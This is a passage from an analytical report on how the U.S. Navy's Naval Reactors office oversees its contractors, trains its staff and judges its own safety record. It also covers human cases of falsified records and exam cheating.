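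The two offices overlap in places. Supervisors also have technical authority over some matters at the waterfront, and those at Groton and Newport News have nuclear staff who manage radiation health programs and the security of nuclear material. For reactor accidents, however, Naval Reactors both sets the technical requirements and checks compliance, according to NASA's account. For flooding, another serious danger aboard a submarine, the Navy divides those jobs between separate offices.

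### Keeping representatives independent

Anyone who works beside the same people for years may start to see problems their way. In the extreme case, which regulators call capture, an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. A representative at a shipyard risks capture because he depends on the yard's workers for information and wants their ship to succeed.

The separate reporting line is the main protection. The shipyard's managers don't supervise the representative, and they would have to take any complaint about him to the headquarters that receives his reports. Rotation also helps, because a field office head who hopes for a senior job in Washington has more to gain from impressing headquarters than from pleasing the yard.

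Outsiders also check the field offices' work. Inspection teams at the laboratories include headquarters staff and representatives from other field offices, who have no friendships at the site. If these teams regularly found serious problems that the resident office had missed, headquarters would have reason to suspect that its people there were overworked or too close to the contractor.

In 2003 the companies that ran the laboratories earned a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early, so they gained little by persuading a representative to overlook a fault. Shipbuilding contracts rewarded companies for controlling cost and schedule, which gave the shipyards a stronger motive to press representatives. The shipyards also had far fewer representatives on site than the laboratories did.

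Federal gift rules also generally bar a representative from accepting a gift worth more than $20 from a contractor, or more than $50 in gifts from the same contractor in a year. A representative may still be influenced by friendship, or by sympathy for a yard manager whose ship is late.

Naval Reactors is responsible for the finished plant, so it expects its representatives to help, and they sometimes work with a contractor to solve a problem. This makes it harder for them to remain independent. Officials described this in 2003 as walking a fine line, because the same people had to be ready to act as regulators. A representative who helped plan a repair may find it hard to admit later that the repair was poor.

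Little direct evidence shows how well these protections work. The 1991 audit is evidence that faults at prototype reactors were reported, but it didn't test whether representatives had become too close to contractors. Naval Reactors' leaders tend to credit the office's broader culture. Bowman told the House Science Committee in 2003 that a "culture of safety" had allowed the office to succeed for 55 years (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). If he was right, the reporting line and rotation may work well only because leaders at headquarters already want to hear bad news.

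Both measures also tie representatives more closely to headquarters. That should make them more willing to report a shipyard's mistakes, but it gives them less reason to challenge a mistake in the specification, because the people who decide their next job may have written it.

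## How does it recruit, train and keep expert staff?

Naval Reactors hires engineers young, trains them itself and fills its senior posts from within. Most of the people who run its field offices therefore started their careers at headquarters, and they depend on it for their next job. The sailors and officers who operate the reactors train at separate schools. Headquarters interviews the officers before they enter, and examines them again before they can run a ship's engineering department or command the ship.

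### Choosing the engineers

Most headquarters engineers join as naval officers. U.S. Navy (2025) rules let students apply once they are within two and a half academic years of graduating. Those accepted can receive more than $4,000 a month for up to 18 months before they graduate, plus a $15,000 signing bonus, according to *Naval Reactors Engineer*, a Navy job advertisement on Handshake.

Three senior staff members interview each candidate, then the director does the same and makes the decision. Steven Krahn describes these interviews in detail in *Naval Reactors (NR)*. He worked at headquarters from 1979 to 1983, and his paper came out in 1996 as an appendix to a report by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association. Krahn was recommending the system to the Energy Department, so he had little reason to dwell on its faults.

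The interviewers come from different parts of headquarters and have no set list of questions. They know the candidate's college, class standing and grades. They might ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, then turn to world affairs or hobbies. They most value intelligence, common sense and forcefulness. Forcefulness matters because a representative in his thirties may have to refuse a shipyard manager with twice his experience.

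Directors still spend a lot of time on these interviews. Houston told the Senate in April 2026 that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, most of whom presumably want to serve on ships.

### From school to signature authority

New engineers now get nine weeks of basic instruction and two weeks at a reactor training site, according to the U.S. Navy's *What to Expect*, a recruiting page. They then spend six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, a postgraduate course, and about three weeks at a shipyard. In Krahn's time, working engineers from the laboratory taught most of the Bettis course, and the students finished by designing a reactor core. Their core had to shut down safely even with one control rod stuck in the withdrawn position. (Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them stops the chain reaction.)

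The engineers commit to five years. The U.S. Navy's recruiting brochure *Nuclear Propulsion Officer Candidate* (2025) allots about four of those years to the headquarters job. New arrivals work under a supervisor, and senior engineers test them on how their decisions would affect the fleet. Those who do well eventually receive signature authority, which has several levels and lets them approve proposals on behalf of Naval Reactors. A junior engineer might draft a reply to a shipyard about a leaking valve years before he has the authority to sign one.

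Headquarters treats this first tour as a trial and doesn't invite weaker engineers to stay. NASA found in 2003 that at the five-year point it offered the best engineers a choice between remaining naval officers and becoming civil servants. So many of the people who direct the program have never worked as engineers anywhere else.

Krahn describes further training for prospective heads of field offices. They worked with each important division at headquarters, then spent one to two years as assistants at a field office, where they studied the site and took written and oral examinations on it. That office's head had to endorse them before headquarters would give them an office of their own.

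Naval Reactors pays well by government standards. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $59.7 million for the salaries and benefits of 246 people, or about $243,000 each. Salaries alone would be lower, and well below what frontier AI developers pay experienced researchers.

### Why the engineers make the decisions

Krahn contrasts Naval Reactors' "technical direction" with the "management oversight" he saw in the rest of the Energy Department. Under management oversight, an official can check that a contractor is on schedule and has filled in the right forms, but has to trust the contractor's engineers if they recommend a cheaper weld. Naval Reactors wants its own people to be as capable as the contractor's best, so that they can spot a weak recommendation and insist on a better one.

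Ships at sea benefit too. In the 1990s, a crew with a reactor problem could telephone headquarters from Guam or Diego Garcia and usually get an answer during the call. Headquarters confirmed any approval in writing within 24 hours.

The office also influences whom its contractors employ. It set selection and training requirements for some contractor staff whose work affects nuclear safety, such as the physicists who help start up a new core. Contractors generally discussed major personnel changes with headquarters before making them. A regulator would have trouble asking for that much influence over staffing at a company it didn't pay.

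### Training the operators

Operators need to run one particular plant safely, often without help from shore. A submarine crew keeping radio silence has to know why each step in a procedure exists, in case something happens that the procedure doesn't cover.

| Stage | Length or form | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Power School | 24 weeks | Officers and enlisted sailors |
| Training on an operating plant | 24 weeks | Officers and enlisted sailors |
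| Requalification aboard ship | Examinations and supervised watches | Officers and enlisted sailors |
| Engineer officer examination | Written and oral, set by headquarters | Officers |
| Prospective commanding officers' course | Three months at headquarters | Officers about to take command |

The two 24-week periods come from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 Gray Book, and the three-month figure for the commanding officers' course comes from Krahn in 1996. Before Nuclear Power School, enlisted sailors attend a separate school to learn mathematics and the technical skills for their jobs. At Nuclear Power School, they study at a first-year college level, while officers take a graduate-level course.

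During the second 24 weeks, students stand watch on a working reactor under instruction and practice handling emergencies. Officers learn every watch station, including the enlisted ones, so they can tell when someone they supervise is making a mistake. When Krahn wrote, about 10 percent of students failed academically, and officers failed less often than enlisted sailors. The director had to personally approve the removal of any officer, which gave him a chance to ask whether the selection process had gone wrong.

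People who qualified ashore must requalify completely on their ship before operating its plant, then keep attending lectures and drills. Officers who miss deadlines for advancing leave the program permanently. The Navy has caught some sailors cheating on examinations, so a pass isn't perfect proof of knowledge.

Senior headquarters engineers teach prospective commanding officers subjects including reactor physics, welding and water chemistry, and the director decides who passes. By the time a captain takes command, he has studied under some of the people who write his ship's requirements, which should make it easier for him to call them with bad news.

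### Rickover's rules

In 1979 Hyman Rickover wrote an article for *Management*, a new federal magazine for government managers. He began by doubting that the article would do any good, because he thought people learned to manage through long experience and hard work. Charles Yang, who runs a think tank on industrial policy and admires Rickover, reprints the article in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*.

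Rickover wanted technically competent managers. His main complaint was that government had filled its senior jobs with people who understood management techniques but knew little about the work. Yang writes in *Rickover's Lessons* that in the program's early days, Rickover had every officer and engineer he hired submit a plan for 854 hours of study at 16 hours a week, or about a year of evenings and weekends. In 2003 NASA found that every manager at Naval Reactors, including the director of public communications, had technical training.

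**Personal responsibility** meant that when something went wrong, people could identify the one person responsible. Rickover thought committees made this impossible. The rule is in slight tension with the office's own procedures, which require several specialists to agree before headquarters answers a shipyard. Naval Reactors handles this by making each specialist responsible for a particular field, while the director remains responsible for the whole program.

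Rickover also wanted people to feel that they owned their jobs and would stay in them indefinitely. Headquarters rotates field office heads, so they don't stay in one job. But an engineer who moves from a shipyard back to Washington is still working for Naval Reactors when a repair he approved starts to fail, and NASA found that engineers treated their recommendations as their own for the rest of their careers.

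Rickover maintained his **attention to detail** by reading constantly. Every night he took home pink carbon copies of everything his staff had written that day, including drafts. When his officers protested that they couldn't keep up with all their own staff's drafts, he told them to make sure he didn't know more about their shops than they did. This let him find problems early, but it required a director willing to work as hard as he did, and his article warns managers not to let trivia fill their day.

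The last rule, **facing the facts**, requires a manager to give up a favorite project when the evidence is against it, whatever the cost or delay. The Navy's return to water cooling after USS *Seawolf* is a plausible example from Rickover's program.

Naval Reactors uses other organizations' disasters to train its staff. By May 2003, the Knolls laboratory had given a seminar on the *Challenger* accident 143 times, to more than 5,000 people in the program. NASA had launched the shuttle in 1986 after a contractor's engineers warned that cold weather could affect the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The instructors tell managers to look for minority opinions, even when nobody has raised one.

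Rickover thought written records mattered because people forget or leave. The office encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which explain the reasons for a technical decision. An engineer who wants to relax a 30-year-old limit can then find out what it was protecting against.

It is hard to know how much these rules contributed to the program's success. Many organizations state similar rules. Rickover also had unusual authority, generous funding and first pick of good graduates, any of which might have mattered as much.

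### How many overseers are there?

The Energy Department's request provides for 246 federal employees, or one for about every 33 of the nearly 8,000 people at Bettis and Knolls. At the average staffing of fiscal 2025, the ratio would be one for every 35.

Most of the 246 staff don't work at the laboratories. About 28 percent of the money for salaries and benefits goes to the laboratory field office. If pay at that office is close to the average, roughly 70 people work there, or one for every 115 laboratory employees. The headquarters staff also direct other contractors.

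However, the 246 are only the people on the Energy Department's payroll. The count omits the naval officers serving their first five years at headquarters, the civilians whom the Navy pays, and probably most of the representatives at the shipyards. It isn't entirely clear which representatives are counted, since the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Naval Reactors FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* mentions some in Britain, Japan and Hawaii.

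An undated Navy advertisement, WayUp's *Nuclear Engineer (Naval Reactors Engineer)*, puts the headquarters staff at roughly 500. If that is still right, the Navy pays more than 300 of them, and the ratio falls to about 14 laboratory employees per overseer. But many of those people work on ships and shipyards, so the Energy Department figure is the better guide to laboratory oversight, though it is probably too low.

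### The costs of growing its own staff

Rickover's interviews were notorious. He sat candidates in a chair with shortened front legs and stood over them while he asked questions. In one story Yang repeats, he told a candidate who liked hiking to bring proof by morning that he had climbed Goat Mountain, which turned out to be a structure for goats in a zoo. The candidate jumped into the enclosure, had a tourist photograph him at the top, and got the job. If the story is true, the office rewarded him for breaking the zoo's rules, although it expects workers to stop whenever a procedure doesn't fit.

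Captain John Crawford acknowledges in *Passing Rickover's Muster* that the interview process was often "uncivil". Insiders defended it by arguing that only stable and devoted people got through. They may be right about the people who passed, but nobody can say how many good engineers Rickover rejected or discouraged from applying. Unstructured interviews are also a fairly poor way to predict performance. The long trial period probably does more than the interviews to protect the office from bad hires.

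The office became more closed as it grew. Early on, Rickover recruited experienced people from shipbuilding, submarines and the atomic laboratories. By the 1960s headquarters avoided hiring experienced outsiders, and even the mathematics teachers at Nuclear Power School were recent graduates whom Rickover had approved. Hiring this way gives everyone the same standards and vocabulary, but it also means few people at headquarters have seen another organization do the same job differently. Studying accidents elsewhere helps offset this, but insiders choose the accidents and teach the lessons.

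Staying in the program could end an officer's naval career. The Navy expected its engineering officers to change assignments every three or four years, which Rickover thought was too short to master a nuclear job. He won extensions for his officers, but this left them without the varied experience they needed for promotion. Some resigned and came back as civilians, while others left altogether.

Today's dependence on the five-year program creates a different problem. Naval Reactors has few outsiders to choose from, so it cannot easily fix a shortage of senior engineers by hiring from a competitor, as a company could. If it loses too many engineers in their thirties, it may be short of section heads a decade later.

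Houston told the Senate that attracting qualified people was "increasingly challenging" because employers elsewhere in the economy also want them. The Energy Department's request would restore staffing to the approved 246 and raise the training budget from $617,000 to $1.9 million, although leftover funds supplemented the $617,000. The department plans for a staff of 252 from fiscal 2028.

Even engineers who stay can lose skills they don't use. Design of the next attack submarine's propulsion plant starts 22 years after design of the Columbia-class plant, the longest gap between submarine plant designs in the office's history. Reactor core design is one of the skills that engineers have used too little. Naval Reactors plans to keep its designers in practice by putting some of the new attack submarine's technology into later Virginia-class boats.

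The laboratories must also compete for staff. For fiscal 2026, the office sought $75 million for a building at Knolls with space for at least 400 people, partly to help recruitment and partly to move employees out of areas with a history of contamination. Congress provided $5 million, and the latest budget plan lists no more construction money for the building through fiscal 2031.

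## How good is the safety record, and what has oversight missed?

At the end of 2024, Naval Reactors' record covered more than 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's own Gray Book says that "there has never been a reactor accident" in that time, nor any release of radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment. The failures that have become public are of other kinds. A submarine crew falsified records, instructors cheated on examinations, and a foundry employee faked tests on hull steel for more than 30 years. The Navy has also lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard.

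The totals have grown a little since 2024. In April 2026, Houston put the distance at more than 179 million miles. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, an undated profile, ends with a standard description of the program that gives a newer reactor-year count of more than 7,700.

The Gray Book makes its claim without defining a reactor accident. The closest thing to a published test is in Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*. The Energy Department requires a formal accident board when an incident gives someone a radiation dose of 10 rem or more from a source outside the body. Federal rules allow a nuclear worker 5 rem a year. No incident in the program has ever reached the 10 rem threshold.

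That test measures harm to people, but a reactor can be wrecked without harming anyone. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a commercial reactor's core melted, yet the highest whole-body doses to workers were about 4 rem. The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power would therefore have stayed under the 10-rem threshold. It seems safe to assume that Naval Reactors would also call a melted core an accident, but any statistical use of the record depends on that assumption.

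### The published figures

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived gamma radioactivity released within 12 miles of shore | Under 0.002 curie in 2025 | Under 0.002 curie in every year since 1971 |
| Average dose to shipyard workers | 0.009 rem in 2025 | 0.007 rem in 2024 |
| Average dose to people on ships, tenders and bases | 0.006 rem in 2025 | 0.005 rem in 2024 |
| Injuries and illnesses at laboratories and training sites, per 200,000 hours worked | 0.73 in 2025 | 2.6 for US industry in 2024, and 0.72 for the Energy Department in 2025 |

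Naval Reactors staff wrote the reports behind the program's figures, and Houston approved them, so the safety record is largely the program's own account, which outsiders can check only in part. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), which Houston also approved, separately covers doses at the laboratories. The industry injury rate comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

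The harbor figure of 0.002 curie (a unit of radioactivity) is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot, according to Mueller and colleagues' environmental report. But the figure leaves out tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the program reports separately. The ships and their bases release up to 200 curies of tritium a year, almost all of it more than 12 miles from shore. Tritium gives off weak radiation and doesn't build up much in marine life, and a single commercial nuclear station releases more. Leaving it out of the total is defensible, but a reader who sees only "0.002 curie" could easily assume that tritium is included.

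Doses rose in 2025 mainly because the shipyards had more ships in overhaul. The combined dose for everyone in the shipyards and the fleet was 340 rem, about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, even though the Navy now has more nuclear ships. Mueller and colleagues also report that nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program adopted a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, well before the federal government did, but it claims full compliance only from 1968 or 1969, depending on the document, so some workers may have exceeded the limit at first.

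At these doses, any effect on health would be hard to detect. For a worker who receives 1 rem over a career, roughly the program's average, the estimated lifetime risk of dying from cancer rises from 20 percent to 20.04 percent. The Gray Book cites studies by Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins, the largest covering more than 370,000 shipyard workers, and reports that none found a cancer risk linked to radiation. But the dose report, which covers more studies, includes one of a smaller group that found the risk of leukemia rose slightly with dose.

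The program's main table of radiation injury claims is incomplete. It lists 1,902 claims since the program began, of which 73 succeeded, but since 2023 the program has left out new claims by veterans. In a footnote, Mueller and colleagues disclose that veterans filed 1,640 claims in 2025 alone and that the Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128, more than all the awards in the table.

The Navy considers all of those awards unjustified. It may be right about the science, because 89 percent of people who filed in 2025 had lifetime doses under 1 rem, and the department weighs other factors in deciding claims. The number of awards also rose after a 2022 law made it easier for veterans to get help for toxic exposures. But the Navy removed the claims from the count because it disagreed with the department's decisions, so a reader who skips the footnote would think such claims were rare.

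The injury rate is good, but comparing it with general industry makes it look better than it should. Many people at a laboratory work at desks, while general industry includes warehouses and construction sites. The rest of the Energy Department is a fairer comparison, and its rate in 2025 was almost identical. Naval Reactors did worse on injuries serious enough to keep someone away from work, with 0.29 cases per 200,000 hours worked, against 0.16 for the department. Mueller and colleagues attribute part of this to strains and sprains among guards in training and workers moving materials.

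Nobody has died in a work accident at the laboratories and training sites since 1986. These injury figures don't cover the shipyards, where much of the heavy industrial work takes place.

### What zero accidents proves

A long run without accidents puts an upper limit on how likely they are. Suppose the chance of an accident in one reactor-year is *p*. The chance of getting through *N* reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pN*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set that chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

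e^(−*pN*) = 0.05, so *pN* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/7,600, or about 1 in 2,500.

If the true rate were higher than one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, the program would have had at least a 95 percent chance of an accident by now. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't tell from the record how much lower. Using 7,700 reactor-years instead barely changes the result.

At a rate of 1 accident per 2,500 reactor-years, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the program would need a total of 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take about another 230 years at its present size.

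The calculation also assumes, not quite correctly, that every reactor-year carries the same risk and that accidents happen independently. The first plants were new and their crews had little experience, while today's plants benefit from decades of corrections. A flaw in a shared design could also affect many ships at once. The limit of 1 in 2,500 therefore applies to the average risk over the program's history, and it could be wrong for a new class of submarine.

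Reactor-years also aren't equally demanding. A submarine waiting at a pier for a dry dock may still add to the total, even though its reactor does little. And we have to assume we would know about an accident. A radioactive release in a busy port would be hard to hide, but damage confined to a reactor core at sea might be easier to keep secret.

American commercial reactors have had one large core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. (The reactor-year figure is a rough estimate from the size of the fleet, which has stayed at around 100 reactors since the late 1980s.) The Navy has had none, but the difference could easily be luck. If naval and commercial reactors were equally safe, a single accident would have about a 40 percent chance of happening in a commercial reactor, because commercial reactors account for 5,000 of the 12,600 combined reactor-years.

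Statisticians usually want that figure to be below 5 percent before they call a difference clear. Changing the commercial total to 4,000 or 6,000 reactor-years keeps the chance between 34 and 44 percent. Some people would also count Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled plant in Michigan where a small part of the fuel melted in 1966. With two commercial accidents, the chance falls to about 16 percent, and it would take four to bring it below 5 percent.

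If naval reactors melted down once every 5,000 reactor-years on average, the Navy would still have had about a 22 percent chance of a perfect record. Naval reactors may well be safer than commercial ones, but the record does not prove it.

Smaller failures happen more often and would make better statistics, but the public counts are of limited use. Mueller and colleagues explain that, as performance improved, the program redefined "radiological incident" to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This was probably good for safety, because it gave managers something to correct even when serious mistakes were rare, but it means that nobody can judge progress by comparing this year's incident count with that of 1980.

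### Other explanations for the record

Even if naval reactors are safer than commercial ones, the reason may be their size and location rather than oversight. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and this heat melted the core at Three Mile Island when cooling failed. Naval reactors are much smaller than commercial ones, so they have less heat to remove. If seawater flooded a naval reactor, it would also help cool the fuel.

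Naval Reactors has also stayed with one family of designs. NAVSEA counts 273 reactor plants and 562 cores over 75 years, but only 33 core designs. Apart from the sodium-cooled plant on *Seawolf* and its prototype, these were all pressurized-water reactors, so engineers could learn something about the other ships from a fault on one. American utilities bought plants from several manufacturers, often with custom designs, and lessons didn't always carry over from one plant to another.

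The crews live under military discipline and close to the reactor. The program is also well funded. The Department of Energy's request for fiscal 2027 is about $25 million for each operating reactor. Much of that is for research and new buildings, but the Navy also spends money on the program from its own budget.

Small size and military discipline can't be enough by themselves to keep reactors safe, because the US Army and the Soviet navy also ran small reactors with military crews, and both had serious accidents. In January 1961, a crew at the Army's SL-1 reactor in Idaho pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The reactor's power surged in a fraction of a second, and the steam explosion killed all three men. Several Soviet submarines also had serious reactor accidents.

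Moving a single rod could start the SL-1 reactor, a design fault that Naval Reactors taught its engineers to avoid. Students at the Bettis school had to design a core that stayed shut down with one rod stuck out. That rule would have prevented the SL-1 accident, which makes it better evidence for the office's methods than the accident count.

The remaining explanations are hard to separate from oversight, because Naval Reactors itself chose water cooling, selects and trains the crews, and persuades Congress to fund it. If its designs and funding explain the good record, the office deserves some of the credit, but an overseer without them shouldn't expect the same results from inspections alone.

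### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive about 200 miles from the coast of Maine. All 129 people aboard died. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and let in seawater, which damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. Without the reactor, the crew couldn't drive the boat to the surface. They tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably formed in the air system and blocked the flow.

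*Thresher* had just come out of months of work at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. During that work, the yard tested 145 of the submarine's silver-brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found that about 14 percent were below standard. It left most of the other joints untested. The yard therefore had good evidence of a widespread fault before the Navy let the submarine go to sea.

Most of this was outside Naval Reactors' responsibility. Other parts of the Bureau of Ships oversaw the seawater pipes and the ballast system. Rickover told Congress that the loss resulted from how the Navy designed, built and inspected its ships in general, and that blaming only one bad joint would be a mistake.

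The shutdown protected the reactor, but Naval Reactors' own operating procedures made it slow to restart and told the crew to cut off steam that might have kept the propeller turning. Those rules made sense for a reactor on land, but on a sinking submarine they protected the reactor at the expense of the ship. Naval Reactors later changed them so that crews could recover power faster.

The cause is still disputed. Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustic analyst, studied recordings of the sinking and argued that an electrical failure stopped the reactor's cooling pumps before any serious flooding. If he is right, the propulsion plant contributed more to the disaster than the court of inquiry believed.

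The Navy responded in 1963 with SUBSAFE, a certification program for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface if water gets in. Every important part and joint in these systems needs written proof that it meets the requirements, such as a material test or an inspection record. If workers later open a certified system, they must document the work and restore the certification before the boat dives again. Auditors check the shipyards' records as well as the hardware.

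Naval Sea Systems Command, not Naval Reactors, runs SUBSAFE. The two programs have similar practices, including strict specifications, written evidence and frequent audits. But SUBSAFE covers only part of the ship and leaves authority over the whole design to others, so it is a useful example of how much an overseer can achieve with a narrower job.

The Navy's submarine safety record since 1963 is impressive. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost only USS *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic on May 22, 1968, with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* had not completed SUBSAFE certification, and the cause of its loss remains unknown.

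This is stronger statistical evidence than Naval Reactors can offer, because there were many losses before the program and chance could hardly explain such a sharp drop. The program may not explain the whole drop, though. The Navy also replaced its older boats with better ones, and the fear that followed *Thresher* may have made everyone more careful for a while, even without new paperwork.

Neither sinking counts as a reactor accident. Surveys of both wrecks, most recently in 1998, found no sign that radioactivity had escaped from the fuel, though seabed samples contained low levels of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal from the reactors' cooling systems. *Scorpion* also carried two torpedoes with nuclear warheads, and the surveys found no evidence of a plutonium leak. The reactors' fuel held up as designed, but 228 people died in the sinkings, so "no reactor accidents" is a narrow measure of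 safety.

### Radioactive discharges

In the program's early years, ships released more radioactivity near shore than they did later, and the Navy dumped solid waste at sea, a practice it banned in 1970. From 1971 on, annual releases near shore stayed below 0.002 curie. These discharges were Naval Reactors' responsibility and to some extent its policy, because ships released excess reactor coolant legally, and the practice was not secret.

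Coolant expands as it heats up, so a plant has to get rid of some of it. The main change is that shore facilities now collect radioactive water in steel tanks, pass it through filters and resin, and reuse or evaporate what is left. Ships still release small amounts far out at sea, no more than 0.4 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year since 1973.

The current controls have missed leaks. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS *Houston* had been leaking radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan, Guam and Hawaii. Workers found the leak during maintenance in Hawaii. The amount was far too small to hurt anyone or to show up in a harbor survey, but the Navy had to tell Japan, which allows nuclear ships into its ports on the understanding that they don't discharge radioactive water there.

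### False records and stolen answers

In 2007, sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* skipped required checks of the reactor plant's water and filled in the records as if they had done them. Poor water chemistry can corrode metal slowly, so one missed test does little harm, but many could hide a growing problem. The practice continued for more than a month before an inspection near the end of the boat's deployment uncovered it. The Navy first disciplined six crew members and later removed the captain.

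The crew belonged to the fleet, but they were operating the plant under Naval Reactors' requirements, so this was a failure of the system the office runs. The Navy found no damage to the reactor. Houston (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 President's Budget Request*, told the Senate that *Hampton* is one of two older submarines the program recently refueled to extend their service.

The *Hampton* case shows a weakness in relying on written records. A crew that fears punishment for a missed test may fake the result, and a false record can look better than an honest one. The inspection caught the false entries, but only after they had built up for weeks. Naval Reactors has no on-site representative aboard a submarine at sea to watch the crew draw samples.

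A larger case came to light in 2014 at the Nuclear Power Training Unit in Charleston. Senior enlisted instructors had shared the answers to a written exam they had to pass to supervise reactor operations. A sailor who was offered the answers reported the cheating. Investigators found that it had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the program.

This was squarely Naval Reactors' responsibility. Its director at the time, John Richardson, announced the case publicly with the Chief of Naval Operations and promised to hold people accountable. The Navy tightened control over its exams and barred suspected sailors from reactor work while it investigated.

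The Charleston case is more troubling than *Hampton* because it lasted so long in a place full of supervisors. The people involved taught new operators to be honest about mistakes. Audits, examinations and years of on-site oversight had failed to catch them. The program found out only because one sailor refused to join in, which is some evidence that its integrity training works, but also that its formal checks had a large gap.

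We don't know how many of the cheaters lacked the knowledge the exam was supposed to test. They also had to pass oral exams and show that they could operate the plant, so a stolen answer sheet wouldn't have been enough to qualify them. These other tests probably limited the damage.

### Bad welds and castings

Several cases at suppliers and shipyards have involved bad metalwork or false test results. Most seem to have affected parts of the ship outside the reactor plant.

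| Case | What went wrong | How it came to light | Naval Reactors' responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull castings, 1985 to 2017 | A metallurgist at a foundry faked test results | A colleague noticed suspicious records | No |
| Steam-pipe elbows, public in 2015 | A supplier made weld repairs without approval or records | Quality checks during shipyard work | Probably |
| Missile tubes, 2018 | A contractor made poor welds, and its inspections missed them | Checks before the tubes went into a submarine | No |
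| Newport News welds, 2024 | Welders departed from the required procedures | The shipyard reported the problem | Apparently not |

The castings case lasted the longest. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that Bradken later owned. She falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for Navy submarines. She pleaded guilty and received two and a half years in prison, and Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle with the government. Prosecutors didn't claim any part had failed, but the Navy had to spend money and engineering time checking the affected submarines.

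For 32 years, some of the written evidence that SUBSAFE depends on was false. Thomas told investigators that she had changed some results because she thought it was stupid to test the steel at -100°F. The requirement may have been stricter than necessary, but she had no authority to decide that. If the foundry had asked for a change, an engineer could have explained the test or relaxed it.

The pipe elbows came closest to Naval Reactors' own work, because they carried steam from the reactor plant to the turbines. They affected three new submarines. One, USS *Minnesota*, spent many extra months in the shipyard while workers replaced a part that was cheap to make but very hard to reach. The supplier had hidden the repairs by leaving them out of the records. This fits officials' 2003 statement to NASA that they learned of problems more slowly at small suppliers than at shipyards.

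BWX Technologies, the contractor that made the defective missile tubes, also makes reactor cores and other heavy components for Naval Reactors. No similar defect in its reactor work has become public. Closer oversight may have led to better work, or the company may have had more practice with reactor parts than with missile tubes. The program may also have corrected a defect in secret.

The Navy told Congress that the welding problem at Newport News affected 26 ships, most of them still under construction. The company said it found no sign of malice, and it retrained its welders and added inspections. The Navy judged the ships in service safe to operate, which suggests that the welds had some safety margin, but the shipyard had still delivered work that broke its own rules.

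The shipyard and supplier cases, like Charleston, show the limits of checking records against requirements. Inspectors can catch an honest mistake this way, but a careful liar will give them a record that passes. Several of these cases ended because someone close to the work noticed something odd or spoke up. An overseer that depends heavily on documents needs to repeat some tests itself and make it easy for junior workers to report senior ones.

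### Late submarines

The Navy's nuclear ships are safe partly because it is willing to keep them out of service. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026) reports that attack submarines lost more than 15,000 operating days over the ten fiscal years to 2025. Some were in overhauls that ran late, and others sat at a pier because they were no longer certified to operate and no shipyard had room for them. The Navy spent about $3.4 billion on these boats and their crews during the delays.

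The public shipyards finished about 11 percent of major submarine overhauls on time in that period. The average overhaul grew from 744 days in the first five years to 809 in the second five.

In its main findings, GAO emphasizes a lack of shipyard capacity, rather than strict nuclear oversight, as the problem. Its earlier recommendations dealt with spare parts, workloads and the use of private yards. For new submarines, GAO blames late deliveries of material and a shortage of experienced workers.

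The Navy's recent progress supports that explanation. Submarine maintenance delays fell by more than 40 percent in fiscal 2026, and in November 2026 Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who oversees submarine programs, credited better supplies of spare parts for much of the drop, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (2026). The exact numbers are uncertain, with one outlet reporting a drop from about 1,400 days in fiscal 2025 to 780 in fiscal 2026, and another a drop from 800 to about 500. If better supplies of spare parts can reduce delays that much without any change in nuclear rules, the rules probably weren't the main problem.

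Nuclear propulsion does add to the cost more directly. A retired submarine needs a crew to look after its reactor while it waits for a dry dock where workers can remove the fuel. USS *Pasadena* began waiting in January 2025 and isn't due to enter the shipyard until November 2028. GAO estimates that the wait will cost more than $300 million. Fifteen more attack submarines could join the line by 2030, at a total cost of about $3.1 billion.

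The Navy has considered removing the fuel at a pier, which would free dry docks, and using smaller crews on the waiting boats. Naval Reactors would have to agree to either change. If it refused, it would be fair to attribute some of the cost to its caution and to ask how much safety that spending added.

GAO's figures cover whole overhauls, so they can't show how many days of delay came from reactor work or from waiting for a decision in Washington. Strict oversight may cause some of the delay, but the evidence that it causes most is weak.

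## Who checks an overseer whose work is secret?

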